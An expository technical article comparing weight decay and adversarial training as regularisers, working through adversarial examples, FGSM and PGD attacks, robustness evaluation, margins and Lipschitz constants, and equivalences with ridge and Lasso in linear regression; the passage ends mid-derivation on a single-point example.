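# Weight decay and adversarial training as regularisers: how each shapes a network's function and its sensitivity to perturbations

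## Background: two ways to limit how a classifier reacts to small input changes

Weight decay and adversarial training are two ways to train a neural network so that small changes to its input have less effect on its output. Weight decay shrinks the network's parameters slightly at every training step. Adversarial training alters the training inputs, within a fixed limit, in whatever way most increases the network's error, and trains the network on the altered inputs. Both are regularisers, meaning changes to training that favour some solutions over others that fit the training data about equally well. Weight decay dates from the 1980s and was first used as a general way to reduce overfitting. Adversarial training dates from the 2010s, when researchers discovered that very small changes to an image can mislead a classifier.

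### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input x, such as the list of pixel brightnesses that makes up an image, and returns a label. In the simplest case there are two labels, +1 and −1, and a linear classifier chooses between them by computing one number, the score:

f(x) = w·x + b

Here w·x is the sum of the input coordinates, each multiplied by its own weight, and b is a constant called the bias. The classifier outputs the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The inputs whose score is zero form the decision boundary, which for a linear classifier is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface in more. A deep network stacks many such weighted sums with simple nonlinear functions between them, so its boundary can bend. When there are more than two labels, the network computes a score for each and outputs the label with the highest score.

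Training requires a loss, a number that measures how badly the score fits the correct label y. With two labels, a common choice is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))). It is close to zero when the score is large and has the right sign, and it grows almost in proportion to the score's magnitude when the sign is wrong. Gradient descent lowers the average loss over the training data by repeatedly moving the weights a short way in the direction that reduces it fastest. The learning rate sets the length of each move.

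A classifier can do well on ordinary test images and still fail on images that look the same to a person. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel an image it had classified correctly. They found a barely visible one for every image they tried, in every network they studied, and called the altered images adversarial examples. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced the accuracy of some networks to zero. Random noise more than ten times as strong made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them kept their correct label, which suggests that the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

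### Norms and dual norms

The size of a change depends on the norm used to measure it, and three norms are common in this field. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, so for w = (3, −4), ‖w‖₁ = 3 + 4 = 7. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, so ‖w‖₂ = √(9 + 16) = 5. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute value, so ‖w‖∞ = 4.

Suppose a linear classifier has weights w = (3, −4) and an adversary adds a perturbation δ to its input. The score changes by w·δ. If the L∞ norm of δ is limited to 1, the adversary raises the score most with δ = (1, −1), which moves each coordinate by the full amount in the direction of its weight's sign. The score rises by 7, the L1 norm of the weights. If the L2 norm is limited to 1 instead, the best choice is δ = (0.6, −0.8), which is parallel to w, and the score rises by 5, the L2 norm of the weights. The norm of the weights that gives the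 largest score change is called the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. L1 is dual to L∞, and L2 is dual to itself (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023, *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*).

This pairing explains why an L∞ attack can change the score a lot by changing each pixel a little. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that if n weights have an average magnitude m, moving every coordinate by ε can change the score by εmn. The effect on the score grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. They trained a linear classifier to tell the digit 3 from the digit 7, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary test images to 99% under an attack of size ε = 0.25.

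### Weight decay and the L2 penalty

There are two ways to write down a preference for small weights. The first adds an L2 penalty to the training loss L(w):

L(w) + (λ′/2) ‖w‖₂²

The second leaves the loss alone and changes the update. At each step t, weight decay multiplies the weights by a number just below one before applying the usual gradient step with learning rate α:

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ) wₜ − α ∇L(wₜ)

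An L2 penalty and weight decay are equivalent under plain gradient descent. The gradient of the penalty is λ′w, so a step on the penalised loss subtracts α∇L(wₜ) + αλ′wₜ from wₜ, which is the second formula with λ = αλ′. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) points out that changing the learning rate while keeping the penalty coefficient fixed therefore also changes the rate of decay, which people often overlook.

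The equivalence does not hold for adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. If the L2 penalty is part of the loss, Adam also divides the penalty's pull towards zero by this estimate. For two weights of equal size with divisors of 10 and 0.1, the penalty pulls a hundred times harder on the second. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no single penalty coefficient can reproduce uniform decay under such an optimiser. Their variant, AdamW, applies the decay outside the division, so every weight shrinks by the same fraction. If the divisors stayed fixed during training, this would amount to a penalty in which each squared weight counts in proportion to its divisor. Adam's divisors change at every step, so this comparison is only a guide to intuition.

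The distinction matters when reading experiments because software libraries and papers often use "weight decay" for both. The effect of a given coefficient also depends on the convention. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical AdamW setting for large language models. In that convention the learning rate multiplies the coefficient, so at a learning rate of 0.0003, weight decay shrinks each weight by 0.003% per step.

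### Adversarial training

Adversarial training begins with a threat model, the set of input changes against which the network should hold. Usually this is a norm together with a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed in that norm. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the objective its standard form, in which w now stands for all the parameters of a network:

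minimise over w the average, over training pairs (x, y), of max L(w; x + δ, y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted δ that most raises the current network's loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. In practice the two alternate. The training program perturbs each example in a batch against the current weights, computes the gradient of the loss at the perturbed inputs and updates the weights. Because the update changes the network, the next batch needs new perturbations.

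For a linear classifier the inner maximum has an exact answer, since the worst perturbation lowers the score's margin on the correct side by ε times the dual norm of w. For a deep network one has to approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(w; x, y))

The input gradient ∇ₓL is the derivative of the loss with respect to each input coordinate. FGSM uses only the sign of each derivative and moves every coordinate by the full ε. This is the best possible L∞ attack on logistic regression, because the gradient's signs don't change along the step. In a deep network, the gradient can change direction within the allowed set, so a single step may miss the point with the highest loss.

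Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xₖ₊₁ = Π[xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓL(w; xₖ, y))]

Here η is the step size, and Π projects the result back onto the allowed set. For an L∞ budget, Π clips each coordinate to within ε of its original value. The attack often starts from a random point in the set so that it does not always follow the same path.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested it on individual images by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points, and found that the final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that relies on gradients. The conjecture has held up better for networks trained against PGD than for other kinds of defence.

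### Robust accuracy and strong attacks

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when a specified attack perturbs them within a set limit. The two can differ widely even in a network trained for robustness. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the public leaderboard RobustBench lists a 2020 network with 88.25% clean accuracy and 60.04% robust accuracy against an attack that may change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255.

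Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, because a better attack might succeed where the one used failed. A weak attack therefore makes a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how easily this can happen with PGD. When a network's scores are very large, the probability it gives to the correct label rounds to one and the computed input gradient becomes exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. They took a published defence with this property and divided all its scores by a constant. This changed none of the network's decisions, but PGD now succeeded on many images where it had failed before. This kind of failure is called gradient masking.

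Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the user does not need to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically, and one of these uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, so masked gradients do not affect it. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 published models, and all but two had lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. For 13 models, the drop exceeded 10%.

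They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. It still has that role, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench. Testing remains uneven, however. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attributed misleading robustness claims to unverified attack code, mismatched models and unequal computing budgets.

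### Two meanings of sensitivity

A network is sensitive if a small change in its input x can change its score f(x) a lot. The Lipschitz constant K measures sensitivity over all inputs. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change, so |f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ K‖δ‖ for every x and δ. The gradient of the score with respect to the input measures sensitivity at a single point. For a linear classifier with weight vector w, this gradient is w everywhere, and K is the dual norm of w.

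The other sense concerns how far an input must move before its predicted label changes. For a linear classifier and Euclidean distance, this is |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, the distance from the input to the decision boundary.

A small calculation shows that these are different quantities. Keep w = (3, −4), set b = 5 and take the input x = (3, 1). The score is 9 − 4 + 5 = 10, and the distance to the boundary is 10/5 = 2. Now halve the weights and the bias. The score falls to 5 and the Lipschitz constant from 5 to 2.5, so any perturbation moves the score half as far as before. The distance is 5/2.5, which is still 2. The boundary has not moved, and an adversary needs exactly the same budget to cross it. (Halving the weights alone would shift the boundary, because the bias would then count for more.)

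The same holds for deep networks. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) repeats the common expectation that networks with smaller Lipschitz constants should be more robust. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, called this argument incomplete, since rescaling a network's output changes its Lipschitz constant but neither its predictions nor its vulnerability. The constant matters relative to the margin, the gap between the correct label's score and the highest other score. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that no perturbation with an L2 norm below margin/(√2 K) can change a correct decision, where K now bounds how far the whole list of scores moves per unit of input change. Doubling every score doubles both the margin and K, so the guaranteed distance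 does not change.

A lower Lipschitz constant therefore makes a classifier's decisions harder to change only if the margin has not fallen with it. This is the main difficulty in judging weight decay as a defence. The weight decay penalty does not depend on the inputs, the labels or the perturbation budget, so it would pull a given set of weights towards zero just as strongly if the training images were pure noise. It can move the decision boundary only indirectly, because the size of the weights affects how much each training point contributes to the loss.

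Adversarial training needs labelled examples to perturb, and someone has to choose the norm and the budget in advance. It acts on the classifier's decisions at the data points, but it is designed to give robustness only within the chosen threat model. It also requires far more computation than weight decay. A seven-step PGD attack adds seven forward and backward passes through the network to every weight update, whereas weight decay adds one multiplication per weight.

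Weight decay and adversarial training can be combined. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani, 2022) gives the usual combination as the adversarial objective plus (λ′/2)‖w‖₂². The penalty does not depend on the perturbation δ, so it affects only the weight updates and does not change the attack on a given network.

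## Linear classifiers: weight decay rescales the loss, adversarial training shifts it

For a linear classifier, we can write down exactly how each method changes the training loss. In both cases, the loss depends on each training point's distance from the decision boundary. Weight decay changes how steeply the loss varies with that distance, while adversarial training subtracts a fixed amount from it.

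### The score is a scaled distance

Let u = w/‖w‖₂ be the vector of length one that points straight away from the boundary on its positive side. Moving an input x a distance t against u changes the score to

w·(x − tu) + b = f(x) − t‖w‖₂

because w·u = ‖w‖₂. The input reaches the boundary when the score is zero, which happens at t = f(x)/‖w‖₂. This t is the signed distance d(x), so

f(x) = ‖w‖₂ d(x)

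and the logistic loss on a training pair (x, y) becomes

log(1 + exp(−‖w‖₂ · y d(x)))

The product y d(x) is the point's distance from the boundary, positive if the classifier gets the point right and negative if it gets it wrong. The boundary's position fixes these distances, and the weight norm only multiplies them. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, therefore treat the norm as a scaling parameter for the loss. The scale does not affect a trained classifier's boundary, but during training it determines which points most influence the boundary's position.

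### Large and small weight norms

If the norm ‖w‖₂ is 50, a point at distance 0.2 on the correct side of the boundary has a loss of about 0.00005, and a point at the same distance on the wrong side has a loss of about 10. As the norm grows, the loss on a correctly classified point approaches zero, and the loss on a misclassified point approaches ‖w‖₂ times its distance from the boundary. Training then minimises the average distance by which points lie on the wrong side. This is close to minimising the number of errors but not identical, because a boundary that passed through every training point would have an average error distance of zero and yet be useless for classification.

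With a small norm, the loss is almost a straight line over the whole range of the data:

log(1 + exp(−‖w‖₂ · y d)) ≈ ln 2 − ½ ‖w‖₂ · y d

Every point now has the same influence on the boundary, however far away it is. The average loss is ln 2 minus half the norm times the average of y d, so for a given small norm, minimising the loss means maximising the average distance from the boundary. Tanay and Griffin showed that the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), has the same two limits. Support vector machines (SVMs) are linear classifiers that combine this loss with an L2 penalty.

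When some flat boundary classifies all the training data correctly, the large-norm limit does not determine which boundary training finds, because every such boundary has an error distance of zero. The logistic loss also has no minimum at finite weights, because scaling up the weights of such a boundary always lowers it. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that under gradient descent without any penalty, the weights still converge in direction to the maximum-margin separator, the boundary whose nearest training point is as far away as possible in the L2 norm. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam can converge to a different direction. On separable data, then, training without weight decay maximises the smallest distance from a training point to the boundary, while training with very strong weight decay maximises the average distance, which can give a very different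 boundary.

### The average distance depends on one angle

Suppose the two classes have equally many training points. Let i be the centroid, or average input, of class −1 and j the centroid of class +1. Since d(x) = u·x + b/‖w‖₂, the average of y d over the training set is half the average of d over class +1 minus half its average over class −1:

average distance = ½ (u·j + b/‖w‖₂) − ½ (u·i + b/‖w‖₂) = ½ u·(j − i)

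The bias cancels. If θ is the angle between the weight vector and the line joining the centroids, this becomes

average distance = ½ ‖j − i‖₂ cos θ

The training data fix the gap between the centroids, so the average distance depends only on θ. With a gap of 10, the average distance is 5 when the weights point along the line between the centroids, 2.5 at an angle of 60° and 0.44 at 85°. It is largest for the nearest-centroid classifier, which gives each input the label of the closer centroid, and for any classifier with a parallel boundary.

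This average has two weaknesses as a measure of robustness. It does not depend on the bias, so a boundary with the best possible angle can still be in the wrong place and misclassify most of one class. The average can also be large while some points lie very close to the boundary, and robust accuracy at a small budget depends on those points.

### How a boundary tilts to fit noisy points

A boundary can have a large θ and still classify ordinary data well. For example, a pixel near the corner of the image might almost always be black. Putting a large weight on it hardly changes the score of a typical image, because the pixel hardly varies. If a few mislabelled or corrupted training images have slightly unusual values there, the large weight lets the classifier fit them. But the boundary then runs close to all the data in that direction, and an adversary can push an image across it by changing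 the corner pixel slightly.

Tanay and Griffin calculated how little such a tilt affects ordinary classification in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). They took normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another, and tilted the boundary from 9° to 81° along the low-variance direction. Only 0.2% of the points were classified differently. If the low-variance direction is perpendicular to the line between the centroids, the average distance falls by 84% according to the formula above.

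They also produced the effect on artificial images. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. An SVM separated these classes perfectly, with weights that matched the nearest-centroid classifier. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so that no classifier could expect an error rate below 2.5%. An SVM with a suitable L2 penalty misclassified 2.2% of the training images, and its angle was about 3°. An SVM that had to classify every training image correctly had an angle of about 87°, which leaves roughly 5% of the greatest possible average distance. This second SVM is the maximum-margin separator for the data, so it makes the smallest distance as large as possible, even though this shrinks nearly all the others.

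Tanay and Griffin found a similar pattern with real digits. They trained SVMs on the digits 3 and 7 from MNIST at seven strengths of L2 penalty, each ten times the next. The angle was about 4° at the strongest penalty and 83° at the weakest. Test error was lowest at the fourth strongest penalty. With the three weakest penalties, training error approached zero while test error rose, and the weights came to look like random noise. Breaking the weights down by direction confirmed that these classifiers relied more on directions in which the images varied little.

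The 2018 paper extended the sweep to every pair of digits. For each pair, Tanay and Griffin trained 81 SVMs on 3,000 images per class, with penalty coefficients from 0.1 to 10 million. Training error was lowest when the penalty was weak, average distance was highest when it was strong, and test error was lowest at an intermediate value. The boundary tilted more for some pairs than for others. Tilting could help much more with 7s and 9s, which are hard to tell apart, than with 0s and 1s. At the strongest penalties, the missing bias term became a problem. The SVM for 1s and 8s had very high training and test errors, although its boundary was parallel to the nearest-centroid one.

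These results support weight decay as a remedy for one cause of vulnerability, a boundary tilted by overfitting. They also challenge the explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues that many small pixel changes add up to a large change in the score. Tanay and Griffin objected that the score also grows with the number of pixels, so the ratio stays the same. To test this, they enlarged the MNIST images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained an SVM on each size. Misleading the classifiers on 99% of test images took L2 perturbations of size 4.6 and 31 respectively, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The enlarged images contained interpolated pixels and a little added noise, so the experiment rules out pixel count alone as the cause but does not show what would happen if the extra pixels carried new detail.

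The protection also depends on applying the penalty to weights on the original pixels. When Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs on pixels rescaled by how much each one varied, the best SVM had a test error of only 1.2%, but its angle was about 86°. Rescaling reduces the penalty on large weights for pixels that vary little. If a pixel varies by about 0.001 and the rescaling multiplies it by 1,000, a weight of 1 on the rescaled pixel acts like a weight of 1,000 on the original one, but the penalty is still calculated from a weight of 1.

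### Adversarial training subtracts ε from the distance

For a linear classifier and an L2 budget, the most damaging perturbation moves the input straight towards the boundary if the classifier has it right, and further from the boundary if it has it wrong. In both cases the attacked input is x′ = x − εyu. Its score, multiplied by the label, is

y f(x′) = y f(x) − ε‖w‖₂ = ‖w‖₂ (y d(x) − ε)

where the label appears twice in the subtracted term and y² = 1. The loss in adversarial training is therefore

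log(1 + exp(−‖w‖₂ (y d(x) − ε)))

Galloway and colleagues describe adversarial training as translating the data relative to the loss, whereas weight decay scales the loss. Adversarial training treats every point as if it were moved ε toward the wrong side of the decision boundary, but the steepness of the loss still depends on the weight norm.

Under any other norm, the worst attack lowers y f(x) by ε times the dual norm of w. For an L∞ budget that is the L1 norm, so the loss is

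log(1 + exp(−(y f(x) − ε‖w‖₁)))

This too is a shift by ε, if one measures the distance to the boundary in the L∞ norm, where it equals |f(x)|/‖w‖₁.

Scaling and shifting the scores affect points near the boundary differently. For example, let w = (3, 4) and b = 0, so the L2 norm of the weights is 5, and take two training points with label +1. The point (1, 1) has a score of 7 and lies 1.4 from the boundary. The point (0.2, 0.1) has a score of 1 and lies 0.2 from it. Halving the weights reduces the scores to 3.5 and 0.5, so both points are still classified correctly. An L2 attack of size ε = 0.7 subtracts 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 from each score, which leaves 3.5 and −2.5, so the second point is misclassified.

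| | Score at (1, 1) | Loss | Score at (0.2, 0.1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 7 | 0.0009 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Weights halved | 3.5 | 0.030 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| L2 attack, ε = 0.7 | 3.5 | 0.030 | −2.5 | 2.58 |

The two changes have the same effect on the far point. Halving the weights halves the near point's already small score but leaves the point on the correct side. The attack moves it to (−0.22, −0.46), well across the boundary, and raises its loss to more than eight times the original value. Adversarial training therefore concentrates on points within ε of the boundary, whereas a smaller weight norm affects all points in proportion to their scores.

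### A penalty inside the loss and a penalty outside it

The term ε‖w‖₁ in the L∞ loss looks like an L1 penalty, but its position makes a difference. An ordinary L1 penalty is added after the loss:

log(1 + exp(−y f(x))) + λ‖w‖₁

(The formula that Goodfellow and colleagues printed for the inner version also multiplies the penalty by the label, which would make the attack help the classifier on examples labelled −1. Galloway and colleagues pointed out the mistake, and the loss above is the corrected form.)

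The gradient shows how the two penalties differ. An outer penalty pulls every non-zero weight towards zero with constant strength λ. The inner penalty pulls with strength ε times the average over the training points of

s = 1/(1 + exp(m))

where m is the attacked score multiplied by the label. This factor is close to one for a point that the attack pushes far onto the wrong side, and close to zero for a point that stays safely on the correct side. The inner penalty therefore acts like an outer one whose coefficient changes during training and always stays below ε. The same factor applies to L2 attacks. In the example above, s is 0.92 for the near point and 0.03 for the far one. An outer penalty of ε‖w‖₂ would add 3.5 to the loss on both points, while the attack adds 2.27 to one and 0.03 to the other.

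Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the L1 penalty is more pessimistic than adversarial training because it still applies when the margins are good. They argued that it is even more pessimistic with several classes, because it treats each class's score as if the adversary could attack it separately, although a single perturbation rarely lines up with all the weight vectors at once. As evidence, they reported that a deep network trained well on MNIST with adversarial perturbations of up to 0.25, while an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on its first layer was too large and left training error above 5%. Galloway and colleagues replied that this was a single trial with an unreported architecture and training time.

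The outer penalty also corresponds to an adversary, but with a different budget. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, proved that the average logistic loss plus ε times the dual norm of w equals the worst average loss an adversary can cause by moving the training inputs an average distance of ε without changing labels. This adversary can leave almost every input alone and move a tiny fraction of them very far, to where the loss rises in proportion to the distance moved. Adversarial training instead limits each input's movement to ε. The average loss plus the outer penalty is therefore an upper bound on the adversarial loss with the same ε, and often a loose one.

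### Does the inner penalty fade?

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the inner penalty can start to disappear once the classifier makes confident enough predictions, since the loss is then nearly flat. They added that this does not always happen, and that adversarial training will worsen underfitting in a model that already underfits. Galloway and colleagues replied that only confident correct predictions make the penalty fade, and that these are possible only when ε is small. They argued that with a larger ε, most attacked points lie where the loss is linear, and the inner penalty acts just like an outer one. It then shrinks the weights, which makes the predictions less confident and keeps the points in that region. They also warned that a fixed ε can exceed a point's true distance from the other class, so that the classifier learns a wrong label.

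Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that, for separable data, the outcome depends on whether ε is below or above the maximum margin, the greatest distance that any flat boundary can keep from its nearest training point, measured in the norm of the attack. If ε is below it, some boundary keeps every attacked point on the correct side. Larger weights then raise all the attacked scores without limit, the factor s goes to zero for every point, and the penalty's pull vanishes, as Goodfellow and colleagues expected. If ε is above the maximum margin, every boundary leaves at least one attacked point on the wrong side. The factor for that point is more than one half for any weights, so the pull never vanishes. The same is true at any ε when no flat boundary separates the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues'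 argument therefore assumes that the classes are separable with a margin larger than ε, while Galloway and colleagues' argument assumes that ε is large compared with the gap between the classes.

Li and colleagues also found that, below the threshold, adversarial training with L2 attacks converges to the same maximum-margin separator as training on clean data, but much faster. With a suitable ε, the error in the direction of the weights falls roughly as 1/√T after T steps, compared with 1/log T for clean training. Going from a thousand steps to a million would reduce the error by a factor of about 30 with adversarial training and by a factor of two with clean training. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) likewise reports fast convergence to a large margin and leaves non-separable data as an open problem. The maximum-margin separator can be strongly tilted,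 as it was on the corrupted images, so adversarial training with a small L2 budget does not by itself remove the tilt that strong weight decay removes.

Above the threshold, Li and colleagues proved that adversarial training is equivalent to clean training with an explicit penalty on the dual norm of the weights. Their proof is for the exponential loss, exp(−y f(x)), and the reason is easy to see in that case:

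exp(−(y f(x) − ε‖w‖)) = exp(ε‖w‖) · exp(−y f(x))

Here ‖w‖ is the dual norm. The attack multiplies the loss on every point by the same number, so the penalty factors out of the average. For L2 attacks, an L2 penalty of some strength would produce the same classifier, because the gradients of ‖w‖₂ and ‖w‖₂² point in the same direction at the solution and a suitable coefficient makes them equal. With the logistic loss, the match is only approximate because the attack changes the relative importance of the points, as the table shows.

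The claim that a large ε makes training unstable is less convincing for linear models. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, note that the adversarial loss of a linear classifier is convex in the weights, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Galloway and colleagues observed that training at ε = 0.25 always reached the same solution, whatever the starting weights. Convexity also rules out one of Galloway and colleagues' concerns, that a classifier might learn to make wrong predictions because this shrinks its penalty. A classifier with all weights and the bias at zero ignores its input and has a loss of ln 2 on every point. If the attacked scores, each multiplied by its label, had a negative average, the average loss would be higher than that.

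This comparison with zero weights also explains why training fails when ε is too large. To do better than ln 2, a classifier needs an average distance from the boundary of more than ε. For L2 attacks and equal classes, that means

½ ‖j − i‖₂ cos θ > ε

so a larger budget forces the boundary closer to the nearest-centroid angle. Once ε reaches half the gap between the centroids, no boundary satisfies the condition and the best weights are zero. For L∞ attacks the limit is half the largest difference between the two average images at any single pixel, which cannot exceed 0.5 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Galloway and colleagues reported that training on 3s and 7s failed at ε = 0.5 and attributed this to instability, but at that budget there is nothing left for a linear classifier to learn. An L2 penalty underfits more gradually. It makes the weights ever smaller without setting them all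 to zero, and their direction still approaches the line between the centroids.

Some of the erratic behaviour may also come from the optimiser. The L1 norm has a kink wherever a weight is zero, so in FGSM training its contribution to a weight's gradient changes sign abruptly each time the weight crosses zero. Ribeiro and colleagues showed that the error bound for gradient descent on this loss shrinks only as 1/√k after k steps. They replaced the norm with a separate variable that must be at least as large as the norm, which makes the loss smooth and improves the rate to 1/k. In their tests on MNIST with ε = 0.01, the smooth version converged to the same minimum faster than FGSM training.

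## Linear regression: when adversarial training and a weight penalty give the same solution

In classification, the penalty inside the adversarial loss can fade once every attacked point lies safely on the correct side of the boundary. Regression has no such boundary, and any attack that moves the prediction further from the target raises the error. Adversarial training therefore behaves more like a weight penalty in regression than in classification, and on some data the two methods give exactly the same weights.

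### The worst-case squared error

A linear regression model predicts w·x for a target number y. Its residual is r = y − w·x, and ordinary least squares minimises the average of r² over the n training points. An adversary who adds δ to the input changes the residual to r − w·δ. With a perturbation budget of ε, the term w·δ can take any value from −ε‖w‖ to ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ without a subscript is the dual norm of the weights. The adversary chooses whichever end of this range moves the prediction further from the target, so the worst-case squared error is

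(|r| + ε‖w‖)²

For example, let w = (3, −4), with a residual of 1 and ε = 0.1. An L∞ attack raises the squared error from 1 to (1 + 0.7)² = 2.89, and an L2 attack raises it to (1 + 0.5)² = 2.25.

Ribeiro and colleagues used this closed form in 2023 to compare adversarial training with two standard methods. Ridge regression is least squares with an L2 penalty, and the Lasso is least squares with an L1 penalty, which sets some weights to exactly zero:

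ridge: average of r² + λ‖w‖₂²

Lasso: average of r² + λ‖w‖₁

Expanding the square in the adversarial loss gives

average of r² + 2ε‖w‖ · (average of |r|) + ε²‖w‖²

For L2 attacks, the last term is a ridge penalty with λ = ε². The middle (cross) term has no counterpart in ridge regression or the Lasso. It multiplies the norm by the average absolute residual, so the penalty is weaker when the model fits the data better. At ε = 0.1, the coefficient on the norm is 0.4 if the residuals average 2 in absolute value, and 0.02 if they average 0.1.

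The cross term also penalises the absolute values of the residuals, with a strength proportional to the norm of the weights. Because an absolute value has a kink at zero, this penalty can hold a residual at exactly zero. A squared residual is flat near zero and has no such effect.

### When the solutions coincide

The cross term turns into an ordinary norm penalty if the average absolute residual does not depend on the weights. Suppose that all targets are positive, that each input variable averages zero over the training set, and that no prediction exceeds its target. Every residual is then positive, and the average absolute residual is

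average of y − w·(average of x) = average of y

With ȳ for this average, the adversarial loss becomes

average of r² + 2εȳ‖w‖ + ε²‖w‖²

The last two terms depend only on the norm and grow with it, so minimising this loss is equivalent to least squares with a cap on the norm. Least squares with a cap on the L1 norm is the Lasso, and with a cap on the L2 norm it is ridge regression. Under these conditions, therefore, L∞ adversarial training gives a Lasso solution and L2 adversarial training gives a ridge solution, each for some λ. Ribeiro and colleagues proved this for weights whose dual norm is at most the smallest ratio |y|/‖x‖ in the training set, which guarantees that no prediction exceeds its target in absolute value. They found no formula for converting ε into λ.

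They also argued that the solutions nearly coincide in large samples if the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, whatever the signs of the targets. They multiplied each input by the sign of its residual and expected the products to average out to zero. This assumes that the signs are unrelated to the inputs, which is reasonable when the residuals are mostly noise. The assumption is less convincing when a large budget has shrunk the weights a lot, because the residuals still contain part of the signal.

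Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, compared the methods on the Diabetes dataset. It has 442 patients and 10 input variables: age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood serum measurements. The target is a measure of how far the disease had progressed a year later. For each method, they computed the regularisation path, which is the value of every weight as the penalty or budget changes. They used 200 budgets for adversarial training.

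The paths for the Lasso and L∞ adversarial training were almost indistinguishable, and both methods set weights to exactly zero. The paths remained very similar even outside the region, marked in the 2023 paper, where no prediction exceeds its target in size. The targets in this dataset are all positive, which helps the paths match. A model that also fitted a constant would have residuals of both signs, and explaining the agreement would then depend on the less certain symmetry argument.

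Ridge regression and L2 adversarial training also gave similar paths, except at large budgets. The ridge weights shrank slowly towards zero as λ grew, while the adversarially trained weights all dropped to zero at ε ≈ 0.3. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that zero weights are optimal exactly when

ε ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖ / ‖y‖₁

Here X is the matrix with one training input per row, y is the list of targets, and the norm in the numerator is the one that limits the attack. As the weights move away from zero, the squared error initially falls by at most 2‖Xᵀy‖/n per unit of their dual norm, while the cross term adds 2ε‖y‖₁/n per unit. Beyond the threshold, the increase is larger than the decrease in every direction, so no small step away from zero lowers the loss. The ridge penalty has zero slope at zero weights, so some small step away from them always lowers the loss unless Xᵀy is zero.

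If the targets are the labels +1 and −1 of two equally large classes, this threshold is half the distance between the class centroids, measured in the norm of the attack. The limit is the same for the logistic loss.

### More parameters than data

When a model has more weights than training points, many weight vectors usually fit the training data exactly. The one with the smallest norm is called the minimum-norm interpolator. Ridge regression approaches the minimum-L2-norm interpolator as the penalty strength λ goes to zero, but doesn't reach it at any positive λ. Adversarial training returns the minimum-norm interpolator at every perturbation budget up to a positive threshold.

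The threshold proved by Ribeiro and colleagues is

ε̄ = 1 / (n · max |αᵢ|)

where the vector α maximises α·y subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1, again in the norm of the attack. Each αᵢ is the rate at which the smallest possible norm rises as the target yᵢ rises.

The formula follows from a tradeoff between fit and norm. Suppose the model no longer fits point i exactly but leaves a small residual of size t. The norm can then fall by |αᵢ|t. The residual adds about 2ε‖w‖t/n to the average loss through the cross term, and the smaller norm subtracts about 2ε²‖w‖|αᵢ|t. The change does not reduce the loss as long as ε|αᵢ| ≤ 1/n. In ridge regression, the same residual adds only t²/n, while the reduction from the smaller norm is proportional to t, so a small enough residual always lowers the objective, however weak the penalty.

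The case of a single training point shows the contrast most clearly. Let y = 1 and let x have L2 length 1. The best weights lie along x, so write w = ax. Ridge regression minimises (1 − a)² + λa², which gives

a = 1/(1 + λ)

Under an L2 attack, the adversarial loss for a between 0 and 1 is

(1 − a + εa)² = (1 − (1 − ε)a)²

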